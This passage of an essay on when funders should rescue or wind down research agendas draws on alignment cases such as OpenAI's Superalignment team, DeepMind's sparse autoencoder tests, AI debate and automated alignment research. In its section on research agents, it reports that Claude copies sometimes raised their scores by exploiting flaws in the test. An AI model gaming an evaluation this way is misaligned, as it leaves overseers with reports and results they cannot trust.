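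A rescue is easiest to justify in a case like this, because the loss isn't evidence about the quality of the work. But rescuers are also most stretched then, since everyone applies to them at once. Nobody seems to have published a systematic follow-up of the grantees, so it isn't clear how many projects ended.

### The closing of OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, but disbanded the team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six anonymous sources, who said the team never came close to getting that share. They said managers routinely refused its requests for more computing power, and nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year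 or 5% a year.

Most of the sources said the refusals got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its computing power. One source disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the start. The Biological Computer Laboratory had been in a similar position because its money depended on two sympathetic Air Force officials.

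Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever's departure. OpenAI then told the remaining staff of about 25 that they would move to other teams. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would emphasize testing the models it was developing over theoretical approaches to future ones. That is a change of priorities, and neither they nor the sources pointed to a failed result. The sources had their own grievances, but OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

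The Decoder reported that OpenAI moved the work into its general safety research under John Schulman, one of the company's founders, but by August Fortune (2024) listed him among the safety researchers who had left. Leike went to Anthropic to work on the same questions. So the agenda survived because a competitor wanted it, and funders can't count on that for an agenda without commercial value.

Reports that a company has closed a team need checking. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* described the closing of a seven-person team in early 2026, but OpenAI had created that team to promote the company's mission, so its closing is weak evidence about alignment research. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its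 AI Risk Team* (2026).

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders because of test results, which it published. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates a language model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a combination of a few "latents" chosen from thousands. Researchers hoped each latent would match a concept a person could understand.

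In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test of sparse autoencoders. They had no list of a model's true concepts to check the autoencoders' latents against, so they tried the tool on a practical task. They reasoned that if it was going to be useful for ambitious purposes, it should already help with something. The task was to spot prompts in which the user wanted help with something harmful, and they chose it partly because they thought sparse autoencoders would have an advantage. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on other prompts that used unfamiliar tricks to disguise the user's intent.

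The rival method was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. It was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using a single latent couldn't even fit the training examples. One using about 20 could, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought this was a poor test. He argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not beat a linear probe here, because the test really measured whether detectors generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the decision was also based on other evidence: several other practical uses had failed, known defects were accumulating, and the successes seemed niche or contrived.

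Marks's point is good, but Nanda's wider case has held up. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on several tasks where they had looked promising, though Nanda was a co-author, so this evidence isn't independent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested them on artificial data whose true features were known. They accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the features. On real models, versions with partly random parameters scored nearly as well as fully trained ones.

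Improving metrics can mislead funders about whether a research agenda is producing useful tools. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately an interpretability tool reconstructed a model's activity, and that this taught it little about whether the tool was useful. A funder who had asked for progress reports that year would have seen the accuracy improve.

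The team would return to research on sparse autoencoders if it found an important and tractable direction, or if others fixed the main defects. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* explains that the team also trained and released sparse autoencoders for every layer of ten of Google's open models. The release plays a similar role to the part-time researcher in the invented example, because other people can now continue the work without paying for the training.

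### Debate, which came back

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge who knows less than either of them. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious obstacle to debate that they had found in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can present a thousand-step argument with one flaw. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong, so the judge has no reason to believe either of them. Relatively little work on debate followed for the next two years or so.

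Research on debate picked up again once language models could argue well enough to take part. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judges couldn't read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. In 2025 Irving and two colleagues proposed a form of debate that avoids the long-argument problem under certain assumptions. By then he was at the UK's AI Security Institute, which made debate part of its research.

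The revival needed a new tool, as the perceptron revival did, so paying a full team to wait from 2020 would probably have gained little. Barnes and Christiano had written a clear description of the obstacle, which made the work easy to restart. But Irving's return to the subject suggests that it also helps if the people who know an agenda best stay in or near the field.

### The Whitaker Foundation's planned exit

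The Whitaker Foundation closed in June 2006 after giving $825 million in grants, mostly to biomedical engineering, the use of engineering in medicine. Its founder, the engineer Uncas Whitaker, had suggested that it spend its whole endowment within 40 years of his death. The foundation's board began to discuss closing in 1990, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Engineering a Foundation's Demise* (2006) describes how it prepared:

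- It spent far more than the usual 5% of its assets a year, reaching $60 million in some years.
- It required universities to match its grants, or nearly, so that they would have their own reasons to keep the programmes going.
- From the mid-1990s it urged other funders to take up the subject. Two large ones, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the Wallace H. Coulter Foundation, did so.
- It announced its plans years ahead, made its last round of grants in 2003, and spent the remaining three years managing them.
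- It moved its money from shares to bonds, so that a falling market couldn't turn the exit into a funding cliff.

The number of biomedical engineering departments in the United States more than tripled between 1991 and 2006. By then the National Institutes of Health had set up an institute for the subject, which was about to give $270 million in grants in 2006, more than four times what Whitaker gave annually at its peak.

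In the Washington Examiner's *Scientists lose funding opportunities with closing of Whitaker Foundation*, one researcher said that the closing, together with tight budgets at the National Institutes of Health, could have a "tremendously chilling effect" on biomedical research. Others worried that the foundation had trained more people than the field could employ, and its president, Peter Katona, admitted that he occasionally worried about this too.

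Most of the praise came from the foundation's own leaders and from professors in the field, one of whom guessed that the field would have taken 20 more years to get as far without Whitaker. A larger limitation is that Whitaker left a growing field with a government agency ready to take over. Its method is a good guide to leaving a field without damaging it, but it can't rescue an agenda that nobody else wants to fund.

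### What funders do now

Coefficient Giving, renamed from Open Philanthropy in November 2025, publishes much more about the work it wants to start than about how it decides to stop funding work. In February 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in 21 areas. The field-building methods that Muehlhauser studied for it, such as workshops and fellowships, are also ways to start new work. Neither Coefficient Giving nor the UK's AI Security Institute seems to publish a general rule for renewing grants.

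An exit grant is a final payment, announced as final, that gives people time to finish their work and find other support. Open Philanthropy made a large one in 2021, when it stopped running its criminal justice programme and gave $50 million over three and a half years to Just Impact, a new organisation led by its former staff. That sum is out of reach for most alignment agendas, but for a group of three people, a year's salary with a clear end date would serve the same purpose. The studies of gaps in research grants suggest this would be money well spent, since trainees suffered most from interruptions.

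A funder's exit is more dangerous when a field depends on that one funder. In 2024 Benjamin Todd, who writes about careers and philanthropy, estimated that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants. That year Good Ventures decided to leave several smaller subjects, partly because its donors had limited time and attention. A group in one of those subjects could have lost this funding even if its work was excellent.

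The AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million and grants of up to £1 million. Its partners include the Canadian government, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, and its funding later grew to about £27 million as OpenAI and others joined. The programme can continue if one backer leaves. But if all the backers' money goes through one selection process, an agenda that the reviewers dislike has had only one chance at that money.

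### Agents that can restart research

AI agents may change the cost of reviving a dormant agenda. In 2026 Anthropic tested this on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one. This was the subject of the Superalignment team's best-known paper. The score measures how much of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy the student could reach with ideal training is closed. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the student gets 65% but could reach 80% with ideal training, the score is 5/20, or 0.25.

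Two researchers spent seven days improving the best known methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude then scored 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. Both models used in the test were very small, and the Claude copies sometimes raised their scores by exploiting flaws in the test. The gain also vanished when Anthropic tried the method in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

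In a later, broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents looked for training methods that reduced ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each researcher had at most eight hours and a single attempt, so the comparison wasn't equal. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results, which is weak evidence against paying experts to stay on standby.

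All ten faults already had public benchmarks. Anthropic concludes that the main bottleneck is now designing evaluations, not having ideas or carrying them out. An agenda with a good test could therefore become very cheap to restart, which would make its old group's head start less valuable. Agent foundations has no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that in work like this, agents could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither they nor people notice. Experts would have to check that research, so they are worth more to an agenda without a good test. When a funder winds down an agenda, the most valuable thing to pay for may be a test that people outside the group can run.

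### Whether to rescue or to end

People who favour rescue argue that closing a group is hard to reverse, whereas a funder who keeps it going can still stop next year. Progress can also be invisible for a long time. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will prove useful, citing Newton and Darwin. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on every task, the work that survives will not necessarily be the work that produced understanding.

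These warnings are reasonable, but they could justify continuing any agenda, including research on polywater. The "one more year" argument will be just as good next year, so a funder who accepts it without conditions may never stop. Meanwhile, the group's students are starting their careers in a subject that may have no jobs for them. DeepMind's team was willing to drop a line of research after a year of work because it judged that the results didn't justify so much of the field's effort.

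As a sensible compromise, a funder can agree with the group, before paying, on a date and a result that would end the support. DeepMind's team does this with its own exploratory projects, which get about two weeks to find something testable, though a theoretical agenda might need two years.

Some signs favour a rescue:

- **The money stopped for an outside reason.** The Future Fund's grantees did nothing to cause FTX's collapse.
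- **Small results keep coming on the main question.** Seeman had a stable DNA junction and then a cube while hardly anyone else was interested.
- **The researchers can name the obstacle, and it looks movable.** Two scientists spent about a decade on the inflammation that had stalled RNA vaccines, and solved it.
- **Someone else will pay part of the cost.** Whitaker's matching rule showed which universities were serious.
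- **The knowledge is mostly in people's heads.** Von Foerster's laboratory had no curriculum, so little of it could outlast its staff.

Other signs favour winding down:

- **Good people leave while there is still money.** Widrow's group gave up on training several layers years before *Perceptrons* appeared.
- **Simple methods win on a test that supporters chose.** This happened to sparse autoencoders.
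- **Outsiders can't reproduce the central result.** This happened with the claims about heart stem cells.
- **Proposals get bolder as results get scarcer.** Von Foerster's last large application asked for over $900,000. This sign is weak by itself, because a desperate group with a good idea might do the same.
- **Others already do the work under another name.** Engineers used Widrow's learning rule without any help from a perceptron field.
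- **Restarting would be cheap.** Debate came back from a written account of its main problem and a few people who remembered it.
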